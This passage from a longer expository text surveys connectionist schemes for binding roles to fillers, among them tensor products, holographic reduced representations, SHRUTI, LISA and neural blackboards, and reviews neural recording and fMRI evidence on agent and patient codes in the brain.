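One repair for crosstalk is to give each proposition its own index vector and multiply by that as well. Let the first proposition have the index (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). The code for "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" is then

JOHN ⊗ AGENT ⊗ FIRST + MARY ⊗ PATIENT ⊗ FIRST + BILL ⊗ AGENT ⊗ SECOND + SALLY ⊗ PATIENT ⊗ SECOND

This is a stack of two tables, one with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) and the other with (0, 2) and (1, 2). "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary" gives a different stack even though both verbs are the same, so the ambiguity is gone. The number of units doubles from four to eight. In general, it is the number of filler units times the number of role units times the number of index units. With 100 filler units, ten role units and ten index units, it is 10,000.

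If each index is a single unit, this is the same as keeping several copies of the whole arrangement, so the number of units grows with the number of propositions the network holds at once. Something also has to assign a free index to each new proposition, and retrieval has to start from the index. To answer "Whom does John love?", the network must first find which index goes with John as agent.

Another repair drops the roles and multiplies the parts of the proposition together. The network binds LOVES, JOHN and MARY in a fixed order, so that each vector's position in the product shows its role. If we leave out LOVES, which is the same throughout, "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" gives JOHN ⊗ MARY + BILL ⊗ SALLY, with rows (3, 1) and (8, 4). "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary" gives (2, 2) and (7, 5). The difference between the two totals is always (JOHN − BILL) ⊗ (MARY − SALLY),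 which is zero only if the two agents or the two patients have the same vector. Smolensky shows that this scheme is a special case of role-filler binding, in which John fills the role of "one who loves Mary" and that role is itself a product.

Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, argue for such products because a network can use them to recover any missing part from the others. They rely on experiments by Halford and colleagues, in which people learned how two shapes moved them among four nonsense strings. Unknown to the participants, the strings stood for the corners of a square and the shapes for horizontal and vertical moves. By the fourth set of new strings and shapes, 12 people averaged 2.00 errors on their first pass through the eight items, compared with the 3.34 expected from simply eliminating impossible answers. In another experiment, people who saw the start and end strings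 could supply the missing shape. Phillips and Halford point out that two-way links between pairs of items couldn't explain this, because every string goes equally with both shapes. They present the tensor network as an outline of how to get this flexibility, not a full model of the data.

Multiplying the vectors for a whole proposition takes many units. If each noun and verb is a vector of 100 numbers, a two-place relation takes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, units, and a three-place verb such as "give" takes 100 million. Guaranteeing that the network can tell any collection of propositions apart can take more units, because their vectors must be linearly independent, and Smolensky notes that *n* linearly independent vectors require at least *n* units. For two-place propositions about 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, that means 1,000 × 1,000 × 100, or 100 million, units, as many as in a network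 with one primitive feature per proposition. Distributed codes save units only if the network holds few propositions at a time and tolerates some error.

Embedding increases the number of units in a similar way. To represent "Sue knows that John loves Mary", the network can take the whole table for "John loves Mary" as a filler and multiply it by the vector for the role of the thing known. This keeps the inner roles separate from the outer ones, and a part of the network that reads only the outermost level won't treat the inner proposition as asserted. But the table of four numbers becomes a block of eight, and each further level multiplies the size again by the number of role units. With 100 numbers per filler and ten per role, one level takes 1,000 units and four levels take a million. Smolensky acknowledged that this growth could be prohibitive. One suggestion was to limit the depth of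 structures, for example to four levels.

Smolensky describes a network that retrieves the filler of one role and then uses it as a role in another binding. Index vectors can be used this way to embed one proposition in another with less storage. For "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally", the network binds the index of the first proposition to the role of the thing explained and the index of the second to the role of the explanation. This takes only one more small table and distinguishes the sentence from its reverse, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's sets of features could not do. The network then has to follow the indices step by step, much as a computer program follows pointers.

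### Holographic reduced representations

Some early models saved units by discarding most of the table. Touretzky and Hinton's system for processing symbolic rules, for example, stores triples of letters, and Smolensky shows that its representation is a three-way product with nearly all the units removed. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, instead adds groups of entries together, so that a binding is no larger than either of the vectors it joins.

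The operation is circular convolution, which is common in signal processing. For two vectors of three numbers, **c** = (c₀, c₁, c₂) and **x** = (x₀, x₁, x₂), the table has nine products. The result has three numbers, each the sum of three products:

- c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

The circular convolution of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 0, 1) is (6, 11, 13). Every entry in the table of pairwise products contributes to exactly one of these three sums. Because the result has the same length as the inputs, the network can convolve it with another vector, and so on to any depth. A tensor product of three vectors with 512 numbers each would have about 134 million entries, whereas their convolution has 512.

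The network can recover **x** only imperfectly from so little. Plate uses random vectors whose entries average zero and whose length is about 1. To retrieve **x**, the network convolves the result with a copy of **c** that has all its entries except the first in reverse order. Each retrieved number is the correct entry of **x** multiplied by the sum of the squares of **c**'s entries (about 1), plus many products of unrelated numbers. These products are as often negative as positive, but they don't cancel completely. Even with only one pair stored, the noise in the retrieved vector is about as strong as the signal.

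A noisy copy is still useful if the network only has to recognize it. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so a vector that is half noise still resembles the original far more than it resembles an unrelated vector. The network therefore also needs a clean-up memory, which stores every known item and returns the one most similar to a given noisy vector. Plate used a simple method, taking the dot product of the noisy vector with each stored vector and picking the item with the largest result.

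To represent "Mark ate the fish", the network adds a vector for eating, the convolution of the eater role with MARK, and the convolution of the eaten role with THE-FISH. It then scales the sum to a length of about 1. Plate simulated six sentences of this kind with vectors of 512 numbers. Each person's vector combined features shared by all people with a random part unique to that person. Decoding the eater role gave a vector with a similarity of 0.62 to Mark, 0.47 to John and 0.41 to Paul, so the clean-up memory returned the right person. Decoding the eaten role gave 0.69 for the fish and 0.44 for the next candidate. For "John ate", which has nothing in the eaten role, no stored item scored above 0.07.

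The vectors for whole sentences also reflect who did what to whom before the network decodes them. The similarity between "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark" was 0.71, but between "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" it was only 0.33, even though the sentences in the second pair have the same parts.

For embedding, Plate used "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", in which the code for "Mark ate the fish" fills the role of the thing caused. When the network retrieved the eater in one step, Mark scored only slightly higher than Paul, at 0.27 against 0.23. Retrieving the inner sentence first, cleaning it up, and then retrieving the eater takes longer but gives the stronger scores of the unembedded sentence.

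Plate also worked out how long the vectors must be. To store *k* pairs of vectors drawn from a stock of *m* items, with a probability *q* of making any mistake when checking every possible pair, the length *n* has to be approximately

*n* = 4.5 (*k* + 0.7) ln(*m* / 30*q*⁴)

For three pairs, a stock of 1,024 items and a 1% chance of error, the required length is about 370 numbers. For ten pairs it is about 1,060, so the length grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. The size of the stock matters much less. With a million items instead of 1,024, three pairs need about 480 numbers. This is still an inefficient use of storage, since a computer needs only 60 bits to record three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. Plate thought the inefficiency unimportant for representing complex structures. These figures are from 1995. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) later developed a more general theory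 of retrieval from summed codes of this kind in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*.

The formula assumes that no vector appears in more than one stored pair. Propositions break this assumption, because "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" uses each role vector twice. If the network adds the codes for the two propositions, the crosstalk is the same as with tensor products. Plate discusses the same ambiguity for colored shapes and suggests convolving each object with a vector of its own before adding. For propositions, that vector is an index, as before. The index no longer requires extra units, but each additional binding in the sum makes every retrieval noisier, so a convolution network needs longer vectors to hold more propositions.

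Another weakness of circular convolution is that, unlike the tensor product, it gives the same result whatever the order of the vectors. When a causal claim has causal claims as both its cause and its effect, the effect within the cause and the cause within the effect therefore get the same combined role. Plate suggested making the order matter by scrambling the entries of one vector in a fixed way before convolving.

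New fillers are easier to add than with the role-specific units Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. A network that learns the name Dumbledore needs a vector for him and one new entry in the clean-up memory. It can then bind him to any role, because the binding rule works on any vector. New propositions are harder. In Plate's simulation, the clean-up memory already contained the codes for all six sentences, so the network could clean up "Mark ate the fish" before decoding its parts. An embedded sentence heard for the first time has no such entry, so the network would have to store the inner proposition as it arrived, or decode the whole sentence in one step and accept margins as thin as 0.27 against 0.23.

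## Binding by timing and by temporary links

A product code puts all its bindings into one sum, so it needs an index to keep two propositions apart. Time can serve as the index. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg argued that the standard account of the brain could not express relations between active cells, such as that two of them respond to parts of the same object. He proposed that the fine timing of the cells' signals supplies this information, with cells that belong together firing at the same time and other cells firing at different times.

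This idea lets a single JOHN unit serve every role in a proposition. For "John loves Mary", JOHN fires at the same moments as a unit for the lover, and MARY fires a few milliseconds later, together with a unit for the beloved. The pattern repeats for as long as the network holds the proposition. "Mary loves John" uses the same four units but pairs them the other way, so whatever the network has learned through JOHN's connections is available in both cases. This conflicts with the second premise of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, that all the features active at one time form a single unordered pool, because the features here form several groups that fire in turn.

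Von der Malsburg's theory also included temporary links. He suggested that synapses, the connections between neurons, switch quickly between conducting and non-conducting states depending on whether the cells' signals are correlated. Later models of propositions have mostly relied on either timing or temporary links.

### Passing a rhythm from buyer to owner

The best-known timing model, SHRUTI, draws inferences from rules. Shastri and Ajjanagadde described it in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning* (1990) and named it in the published version (1993). They wanted to explain inferences that people draw within a fraction of a second and without noticing. In their example, the wolf is about to attack Little Red Riding Hood, hears woodcutters nearby and decides to wait. Readers understand why at once, although a full explanation takes many steps (she would scream, the woodcutters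 would hear her and come, and they might hurt the wolf).

SHRUTI has one unit for each person or thing and one for each role of each relation. Buying, for instance, has a unit for the buyer and a unit for the thing bought. In the 1990 version, every active unit fires once every 10 milliseconds for about 1 millisecond, so each cycle has room for about ten time slots. Each person or thing under consideration gets its own slot, which Shastri and Ajjanagadde call a phase. A role is bound to Mary when its unit fires in her slot.

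A rule consists of permanent connections between role units. For "whoever buys something owns it", one connection runs from buyer to owner and another from the thing bought to the thing owned. A unit that receives a rhythmic input starts to fire in the same slot as that input, one cycle later. If Mary buys a book, and a second rule says that owners can sell what they own, the activity develops like this:

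| Time slot | At the start | One cycle later | Two cycles later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's | MARY, buyer | MARY, buyer, owner | MARY, buyer, owner, possible seller |
| The book's | BOOK, thing bought | BOOK, thing bought, thing owned | BOOK, thing bought, thing owned, thing for sale |

After 20 milliseconds, the network has derived that Mary can sell the book. The buyer unit passed on its firing rhythm, so the network did not need to look up who the buyer was or have a connection between MARY and the owner unit. The same process would work for any other buyer. All the rules can operate at once, so the time an inference takes depends on the length of the chain, not on the number of rules in the network.

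For the earlier vocabulary of 1,000 nouns and 100 two-place verbs, SHRUTI needs 1,000 noun units, 200 role units, and a couple of control units for each verb. It can distinguish John as the agent of loving from John as the agent of hating. The scheme that tagged each noun with a role and a verb needed 200,000 primitive features to do this. A new noun adds one unit to SHRUTI, compared with 200 in that scheme.

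Each fact in long-term memory has a unit that detects a particular pattern of timing. The unit for the fact that John gave Mary a book switches on only if it receives an unbroken signal from the giving relation for a whole cycle. The giver unit interrupts this signal whenever it fires, unless JOHN fires at the same moment and cancels the interruption. MARY and BOOK do the same for the recipient and the gift. If the question is whether Susan gave Mary the book, the giver unit fires in time with SUSAN rather than JOHN, so the signal is interrupted and the fact unit stays off.

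Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network shows how a brain could use bindings, but they did not explain how it first forms them from a sentence. When someone hears "Mary bought a Porsche", something has to make MARY and the buyer unit fire in step. Shastri and Ajjanagadde considered this question beyond their paper's scope, but suggested that a "searchlight" mechanism proposed by Francis Crick, which sends bursts of activity to selected groups of neurons, might do it.

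### Limits on slots and on repeated relations

The number of slots limits how many people and things the network can keep track of, but not the number of bindings, since any number of role units can fire in Mary's slot. Shastri (1992), in *Neurally Motivated Constraints on the Working Memory Capacity of a Production System*, estimated the limit from recordings of cat visual cortex. The slowest rhythms there had a cycle of about 28 milliseconds, and he cautiously estimated that a slot was 6 milliseconds wide, which leaves room for about five people or things. Seven would need slots of 4 milliseconds. He thought slots shorter than 3 milliseconds unlikely, which put the upper limit at about ten.

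Shastri found it remarkable that this limit was so close to George Miller's estimate that people can hold seven items, plus or minus two, in short-term memory. The match is weak evidence for the model. The 1990 report had also reached a limit of ten, but with a cycle of 10 milliseconds and a pulse of 1 millisecond. Both durations then roughly tripled, which left their ratio almost unchanged.

Small timing errors also build up along a chain of rules. Shastri and Ajjanagadde calculated that if each connection shifts a pulse by up to 5% of its width, a network with seven entities can follow chains of four steps before neighboring slots might overlap. With five entities, the slots are farther apart and the chain can have ten steps. These are worst cases, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

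The network has a more serious limit when a thought uses the same relation twice. If John, Mary, Bill and Sally have slots 1 to 4, then for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" the lover unit fires in slot 1, the beloved unit in slot 2, the hater unit in slot 3 and the hated unit in slot 4. Swapping Mary and Sally would swap slots 2 and 4, which gives a different pattern. But for "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally", the lover unit fires in slots 1 and 3 and the beloved unit in slots 2 and 4, and "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary" produces the same pattern. This is Jackendoff's problem of 2, and the basic network avoids it only by allowing each relation one active fact at a time.

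That restriction rules out very simple inferences. Anyone who knows that Mary is John's spouse knows that John is Mary's spouse, but the network must represent the spouse relation twice to draw that conclusion. Mani and Shastri (1992), in *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem Using Temporal Synchrony*, solved this by giving each relation several complete banks of role units. Loving, for example, has a first, second and third lover unit, each with its own beloved unit. A switching circuit in front of each relation sends a new fact to a free bank, discards duplicates, and ignores further facts when the banks are full.

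With three banks, the network can infer that John is jealous of Tom from the facts that John loves Susan and Susan loves Tom. In Shastri's simulation this took 320 milliseconds. Using three banks triples the number of units that represent relations and their stored facts, and can increase the number that encode rules up to ninefold. Shastri therefore predicted that the brain has no more than about three banks per relation.

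Some of the duplication that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to has thus returned, but now the roles are duplicated instead of the fillers. The network has three lover units and only one JOHN. This is much less harmful than having one feature for every proposition, because the number of copies depends on how often a person uses one relation in a single episode of reasoning and doesn't grow with the vocabulary. But the rules now have to reach every copy, so a rule that the network learned through one bank would not automatically apply to the others. The wiring also sets a fixed limit on the number of copies, whereas a person can understand a sentence that lists four love affairs even if they can't keep all four straight at once.

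Embedding is also difficult because synchronous firing has no direction. As the psychologist Bradley Love noted in 1998, it doesn't mark which of two units is the role and which is the filler. If one unit fires in step with a second, and the second with a third, all three fire together. This works for a rule that passes Mary's slot from buyer to owner, but not for a structure whose parts have parts. In "Sue knows that John loves Mary", the unit for the thing known can't fire in John's and Mary's slots, because that would mean that Sue knows John and Mary. The proposition needs its own slot and a unit to represent it.

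### LISA and the return of role-filler units

Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, used timing for binding in a model of analogy called LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies). Unlike SHRUTI, LISA uses distributed codes. Its bottom layer consists of semantic units that stand for features. To represent "John loves Mary" in working memory, the features of John fire in synchrony with the features of the lover role, and then the features of Mary fire in synchrony with those of the beloved role.

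Holyoak and Hummel argue that binding by timing preserves John's identity better than a tensor product does. Tensor products that bind John to unrelated roles, such as runner and eater, have zero similarity. LISA activates John's features and the role's features together on separate units, so John's half of the pattern is the same in both bindings. A unit that has learned to respond to John's features will therefore respond to John in any role. If the filler and role vectors have equal magnitude, the two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

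A rhythm lasts only as long as the units keep firing, but a person can remember for years that John loves Mary. Hummel and Holyoak therefore gave LISA dedicated units for long-term storage. One unit stands for John, another for the lover role, and a third, called a sub-proposition unit, joins the two. Mary has a corresponding set, and a proposition unit connects the two sub-proposition units. When LISA recalls the fact, the sub-proposition units become active one after the other, and each activates the features of its own role and filler together, which restores the rhythm.

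The sub-proposition unit is tied to one filler in one role, so it is a role-specific feature of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. Holyoak and Hummel object to networks that rely solely on such units, because a unit for John-as-lover "is simply a symbol for that conjunction" and doesn't bind JOHN to anything. They nevertheless concede that a network needs units of this kind, or something equivalent, to store knowledge.

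This concession is limited because LISA creates these units only when it needs them. A person who has memorized 10,000 facts of the form "John loves Mary" would need 20,000 sub-proposition units and 10,000 proposition units. A network with a primitive feature for every proposition it could represent would need 100 million features. The objection's first premise also requires the units to be atomic, but LISA's are not, since the unit for John-as-lover connects to the same features as the unit for John-as-beloved.

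The storage units also help keep propositions apart. When two facts share a verb, such as "loves", the same groups of features fire in turn no matter which lover is paired with which beloved, and the proposition units record the pairing. In effect, these units are indices, like the extra vectors that separate propositions in a product code.

LISA can handle new fillers. After only two examples, answering 1 with 1 and 2 with 2, it formed a general rule for numbers and then answered "flower" with "flower", although its codes for flowers and numbers shared no features. But Holyoak and Hummel had supplied the roles "input" and "output" themselves, and they acknowledged that they couldn't fully explain how a learner discovers such roles.

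### Jackendoff's challenge and temporary links

Jackendoff thought any account of language in the brain should solve four problems, one of which was the problem of 2. Another was scale, because even a short sentence involves many bindings at once among sounds, word classes, phrases and meanings. The third was how neurons encode variables, as they must if someone who knows what a rhyme is can recognize one in words they have never heard before. The fourth was how the brain combines structures from long-term memory, such as idioms, with those it builds on the spot.

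Timing models handle variables well, since SHRUTI's owner unit works for any owner. LISA's pair of codes addresses the relation between working memory and long-term memory. Scale and repetition are harder for timing models. They can represent Jackendoff's little star beside a big star if each star has its own time slot. The STAR unit then fires in both slots, in step with LITTLE in one and with BIG in the other. But a second pair of stars, also one beside the other, would need a second copy of the role units for "beside". If every phrase and word needed a slot as well as every object, a long sentence would soon use up the ten or so slots that Shastri thought possible.

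Van der Velde and de Kamps proposed a "neural blackboard", which replaces slots in time with places in a network. These places are general-purpose groups of neurons, some for nouns and some for verbs, that temporary links can join. To represent "John loves Mary", JOHN links to one noun place, MARY to another and LOVES to a verb place. JOHN's place then links to the verb place as agent, and MARY's as patient. Small circuits hold each link open by continuing to fire, and the sentence stays in memory until their activity fades.

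If Bill also loves Sally, the network uses two more noun places and a second verb place, and LOVES links to both verb places. The two facts stay separate because Bill's place links to the second verb place. To find out whom John loves, the network activates JOHN and LOVES, which together favor the first verb place, and then opens the patient link from there to reach MARY. The units can all be active at once because the binding doesn't depend on when they fire. Embedding works too, because a clause can have its own place and link to the verb "knows".

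Shastri and Ajjanagadde had objected to temporary links because a link can only open where a physical connection already exists. With the same 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, connecting each noun directly to each role of each verb would take 200,000 connections, and the problem of 2 would remain.

The places in the blackboard reduce this number considerably. With ten noun places and ten verb places, the network needs 10,000 possible links from nouns to places, 1,000 from verbs to places, and 200 among the places (ten times ten for each of the two roles), for a total of 11,200. Each new noun adds ten links. The network duplicates only the empty places, not the fillers or the verbs, and the number of places limits how much it can hold at once. The links are very much like the syntax that Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionists would have to bring back, although the network never copies the symbol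 for John as a computer program does. The gates also need a controller, which must contain a good deal of grammar to open the right link for each word of a sentence.

Short-lived changes in synapses could hold a link through pauses in firing, as von der Malsburg's fast synapses would. The connection between two bound items strengthens and then fades, and the binding disappears with it. Huyck (2009) developed a model of this kind in *Variable binding by synaptic strength change*, and the lecture notes *Variable Binding* briefly describe the approach. The network still needs a possible connection between every pair of items it might have to bind.

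### Synchrony in recordings from the brain

Evidence from vision made timing models attractive. In 1989 Charles Gray and Wolf Singer reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a moving bar of light with a rhythm closely tied to that of the surrounding tissue. In later recordings by Gray and colleagues, summarized by Shastri, cells synchronized at 35 to 65 cycles per second. They usually synchronized within a few cycles, stayed within 3 milliseconds of one another and could remain synchronized for several hundred milliseconds. SHRUTI requires about this precision and duration. Shastri and Ajjanagadde claimed only that the brain has the basic ingredients, not that it encodes rules as their network does.

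However, rhythms that occur when an animal sees an object might be a by-product of seeing it. The stronger test is whether synchrony changes when the grouping changes. Thiele and Stoner (2003), in *Neuronal synchrony does not correlate with motion coherence in cortical area MT*, recorded from neurons in monkeys looking at two overlapping striped patterns. Small changes in the image make the patterns look like either one moving surface or two surfaces sliding over each other. If synchrony binds features, it should be greater when the patterns look like one surface, but Thiele and Stoner found significantly less synchrony in that case. Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse (2004), in *Synchrony and covariation of firing rates in the primary visual cortex during contour grouping*, had monkeys work out which line segments belonged to the same curve, and found that synchrony was unrelated to the grouping.

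In *Solving the binding problem* (2023), Roelfsema reviewed the evidence on both sides and concluded that neurons representing features of the same object are bound when they increase their firing rates together, as they do when the animal attends to the object, and that oscillations and synchrony are unrelated to binding. He is a long-standing critic of binding by synchrony, and the review draws partly on his own experiments. Still, direct tests have gone against the theory often enough that the early recordings no longer provide much support for it. Von der Malsburg has also changed his emphasis. In *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018), he holds that the neural code consists of structured "net fragments" that form as the network organizes itself, which makes the pattern of connections central.

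These experiments tested how the brain groups parts of a visible object, not how it represents who loves whom, and a mechanism missing from the visual cortex could exist elsewhere. Holyoak and Hummel cite some evidence of synchrony in tasks that depend on the frontal cortex. But proponents of timing models used the visual findings as their main biological argument, and because that argument failed, SHRUTI's millisecond slots have little direct support.

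Raised firing rates could not obviously replace synchrony. They can mark JOHN and the lover role as belonging together, but if the rates for MARY and the beloved role rise at the same time, all four units stand out equally and the pairing is lost. The network would have to highlight one pair at a time. LISA's groups of features already become active one after another, and they might be able to do so more slowly than synchrony requires. The network would still have to store the inactive pairs, which a temporary link or a dedicated role-filler unit could do.

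## Agent and patient codes in the human brain

Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, looked for brain activity that encodes the roles people and animals play in a sentence. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. They trained classifiers, much like the linear probes used on language models, to recognize patterns of activity across many voxels.

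### Reading roles from a scan

In the first experiment, people read pairs of sentences that use the same words with the roles reversed, such as "the grandfather kicked the baby" and "the baby kicked the grandfather". Each proposition appeared in both active and passive form, so neither the words nor their order was enough to identify it. Using activity in the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a strip near the left ear, a classifier could tell the two propositions apart. The linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2015) puts its accuracy at about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

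The blog points out that speakers almost never confuse such sentences, so it is odd for the region behind this ability to fail 43% of the time. Scanner noise is the most likely explanation. Frankland told the press that there had been little direct evidence for agent and patient variables, and the blog objects that languages everywhere distinguish the two. Behavioral experiments also support the distinction. In one described in *Thematic roles*, Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed people a picture, such as one of a girl pushing a boy, for as little as 37 milliseconds. The viewers could still identify the agent more often than chance. The open questions for imaging were where the brain keeps this information and in what form.

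Frankland and Greene also checked whether another part of the brain might use the information. The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded more to a sentence about a grandfather kicking a baby than to the reverse, and activity patterns in the temporal region predicted this response. A region in the right hemisphere distinguished the sentences about as well, but its activity did not predict the amygdala's response, so they set it aside. As the blog notes, this doesn't show that the region lacks the information.

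The second experiment looked for each role separately. Twenty-five people read sentences that combined four nouns (man, girl, dog and cat) with five verbs (chased, scratched, bumped, approached and blocked). No noun filled both roles, which left 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 propositions. Each person read every proposition six times, for 360 trials. Frankland and Greene trained one classifier to identify the agent in sentences with four of the verbs, then tested it on sentences with the fifth. If the fifth verb was "chased", the classifier could identify the dog as the agent in "the dog chased the man" only by relying on a pattern for dog-as-agent that also occurs when the dog scratches or bumps someone. They trained and tested another classifier in the same way for patients.

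Two neighboring areas passed the test. The one along the upper bank of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe, carried information about the agent but not detectably about the patient. The other, on the outer side of the ridge above the groove and closer to the ear, showed the opposite pattern. The effects were tiny, with accuracy at most one percentage point above the 25% expected from guessing among four nouns. For one person, that is fewer than four extra correct answers in 360 trials, so the finding depends on the effect recurring across participants.

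### Two registers and one dog

Frankland and Greene compared the two areas to the data registers of a computer, fixed locations that hold the current values of variables. The arrangement also closely resembles the agent and patient modules of Hinton and colleagues. The dog as agent and the dog as patient are patterns in different areas, so they are role-specific features of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected.

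Two such registers don't cause the explosion of features, because they hold only one proposition at a time. In Neuroscience News' *Building New Thoughts*, Greene likewise rejects a dedicated feature for every proposition, arguing that the brain can't reserve a set of neurons in case somebody says that Joe Biden beat Vladimir Putin at Scrabble.

The complaint that the two codes for "dog" are unrelated is harder to answer. It would be much weaker if both registers took their contents from a single code for "dog", because what a person learned about dogs could then be stored once, with that code. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* describes such a network, with simulations designed to reproduce Frankland and Greene's results. One group of neurons represents a word's identity regardless of its role and connects to separate groups for the roles.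 A classifier should be able to read a word's role from the role groups but not from the identity group. Like van der Velde and de Kamps's blackboard, the network duplicates the places for concepts but not the concepts themselves.

The imaging data fit this model but don't establish it. Frankland and Greene trained and tested their classifiers on the same role, so their results show that the brain reuses the dog-as-agent pattern across verbs, not that it uses one dog code for both roles. The two areas are hard to compare directly because their voxels don't correspond one to one. A researcher could instead check whether nouns with similar patterns in one area, such as "dog" and "cat", also have similar patterns in the other. In *Man Bites Dog* (2015), Frankland, Greene and colleagues found no positive evidence that the temporal region groups nouns by meaning or sound.

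There is some evidence for a shared code elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues (2018) predicted brain activity during reading from ratings of word meanings on 65 features, such as how strongly a word evokes a sensation or an emotion. Parts of the left temporal, parietal and frontal cortex encoded meaning for words in every grammatical position tested, with several components in common across positions. Registers could draw on such a code, but nobody has traced the connection.

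All of Frankland and Greene's sentences stated a single proposition. Their experiments don't show how two registers would represent a sentence with two agents, such as "The dog chased the man and the cat scratched the girl."

### Do the two codes overlap?

Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalyzed the data from the second experiment. They compared two hypotheses, both of which assume that the brain's response to a proposition is the sum of a pattern for the agent and a pattern for the patient. Under the localist hypothesis, the patterns use separate sets of units, as registers do. Under the distributed hypothesis, they share units, as they can in Smolensky's tensor products when the role vectors are distributed.

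The original analysis couldn't determine whether an area encodes one role or both. A scan taken after "the man chased the cat" contains traces of both the man as agent and the cat as patient. A classifier trained only on agents treats the variation due to patients as noise. If the signal for one role is weaker, its classifier may fail even though the information is there, and the area will look more specialized than it is.

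Lalisse and Smolensky therefore built two kinds of model. The single-pattern model for agents estimated the average activity for each noun as agent, then picked the noun whose pattern correlated best with a new scan. The mixed model estimated the contributions of agents and patients together. To identify the agent, it was given the true patient, predicted the whole pattern for that patient combined with each of the four possible agents, and picked the best match.

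Adding the patient to the model should help if the agent and patient codes overlap, but not if the agent area contains nothing about patients, because its activity would then be the same whoever the patient is. As in the original study, Lalisse and Smolensky always tested the models on a verb left out of the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with an asterisk marking results significantly above the 25% expected from guessing.

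| Area | Agent, single model | Agent, mixed model | Patient, single model | Patient, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent area | 25.6 | 26.1* | 25.6 | 26.3* |
| Original patient area | 25.9 | 26.0* | 26.5* | 27.3* |
| Both areas together | 25.9* | 26.1* | 26.6* | 27.1* |

The mixed model did better in all six comparisons, significantly so in the three for patients. The single-pattern model failed to identify agents reliably in the supposed agent area. Lalisse and Smolensky concluded that both areas carry information about both roles, in overlapping patterns "quite unlike the data registers of a computer". They suggested that differences in method may explain the conflict with the original result. For example, they used all the voxels in an area at once, whereas Frankland and Greene averaged the accuracies of many small neighborhoods.

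This evidence is weak. The best accuracy, 27.3%, is about 98 correct answers in 360, compared with 90 from guessing. Lalisse and Smolensky call their analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. The 25% baseline may also be slightly off for the mixed model. No noun filled both roles, so one of the four candidates was always a sentence that never occurred, like "the dog chased the dog". If the model happened to choose that candidate 22% of the time instead of 25%, it would score 26% without learning anything from the scan. If it chose that candidate more than 25% of the time, the test would be too strict.

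Lalisse and Smolensky also used each role's patterns to identify the filler of the other role. With the voxels of both areas, patient patterns identified agents 25.9% of the time, which was significant, but agent patterns identified patients only 25.1% of the time. One possible reason is that the patient patterns include a component for the noun itself, whatever its role, which would be the kind of reuse that answers Fodor and Pylyshyn. But every prediction of the mixed model combines an agent part and a patient part, so the test can't isolate such a component, and they consider the evidence equivocal. They also did not examine whether the brain builds dog-as-agent and dog-as-patient from a dog pattern and a role pattern. Even if their conclusion is right, it supports overlapping codes in general, not tensor products in particular.

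### Agents in general and chasers in particular

In a larger experiment, *Two Ways to Build a Thought* (Frankland and Greene, 2020) tested how general the roles are. The 48 participants each read 240 sentences once, built from six animals and eight verbs. The sentences were odd enough ("the moose surprised the crow") that the participants had probably never seen them before. Frankland and Greene fitted models that predict each voxel's activity from the parts of a sentence, using 200 sentences for fitting and the other 40 for testing. One model included only which nouns were present. Another used broad roles, such as moose-as-agent, that apply to many verbs. A third used narrow roles, such as moose-as-chaser, that apply to one verb.

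Only the narrow model predicted activity in a region of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In the left mid-superior temporal cortex, a significant cluster of voxels had activity that only the broad model predicted. The evidence for the broad model was weaker, because its result just missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.078) in a follow-up test on participants whose data had not helped to locate the cluster.

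Narrow codes correspond to the 200,000-feature scheme in the earlier table. Frankland and Greene think the brain may need both broad and narrow codes, because a broad agent code omits details such as how a woman looks different when chasing than when climbing. Part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, had unusually dissimilar activity patterns for sentences that shared a narrow combination, such as "the hawk surprised the moose" and "the hawk surprised the crow". This effect was weak, but it may help the brain keep similar events apart in memory.

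The experiment also separated a noun's role in the event from its grammatical position. "Hawk" is the subject of both "the hawk frightened the moose" and "the hawk noticed the moose", but the moose has the experience in the first and the hawk has it in the second. A model that grouped nouns by their role in the event significantly predicted activity in the temporal lobe, while one that grouped them by underlying subject and object did not, but the difference between the two models was not significant.

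Later analysis only partly supported the existence of separate agent and patient areas. Frankland and Greene had used some of these data in 2015 to replicate their original finding. With the full set and the new method, they again found information about the agent nearer the middle of the head and information about the patient nearer the ear. But the information in the two areas did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), and Frankland and Greene acknowledge that it remains unclear whether the two roles have distinct locations. The best-supported finding is that the temporal region has codes for a noun in a given role that recur across verbs.

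### Limits of imaging

The 2015 study used fMRI voxels 1.5 millimeters on each side, and Yale Scientific reports that the scans mapped activity in small regions of roughly a million neurons. Two intermingled populations of neurons, one for agents and one for patients, would therefore look like a single overlapping code. Lalisse and Smolensky's result counts against separate patches of cortex for the two roles, but it can't rule out separate sets of neurons. Imaging also can't show whether any single neuron responds to the dog in both roles.

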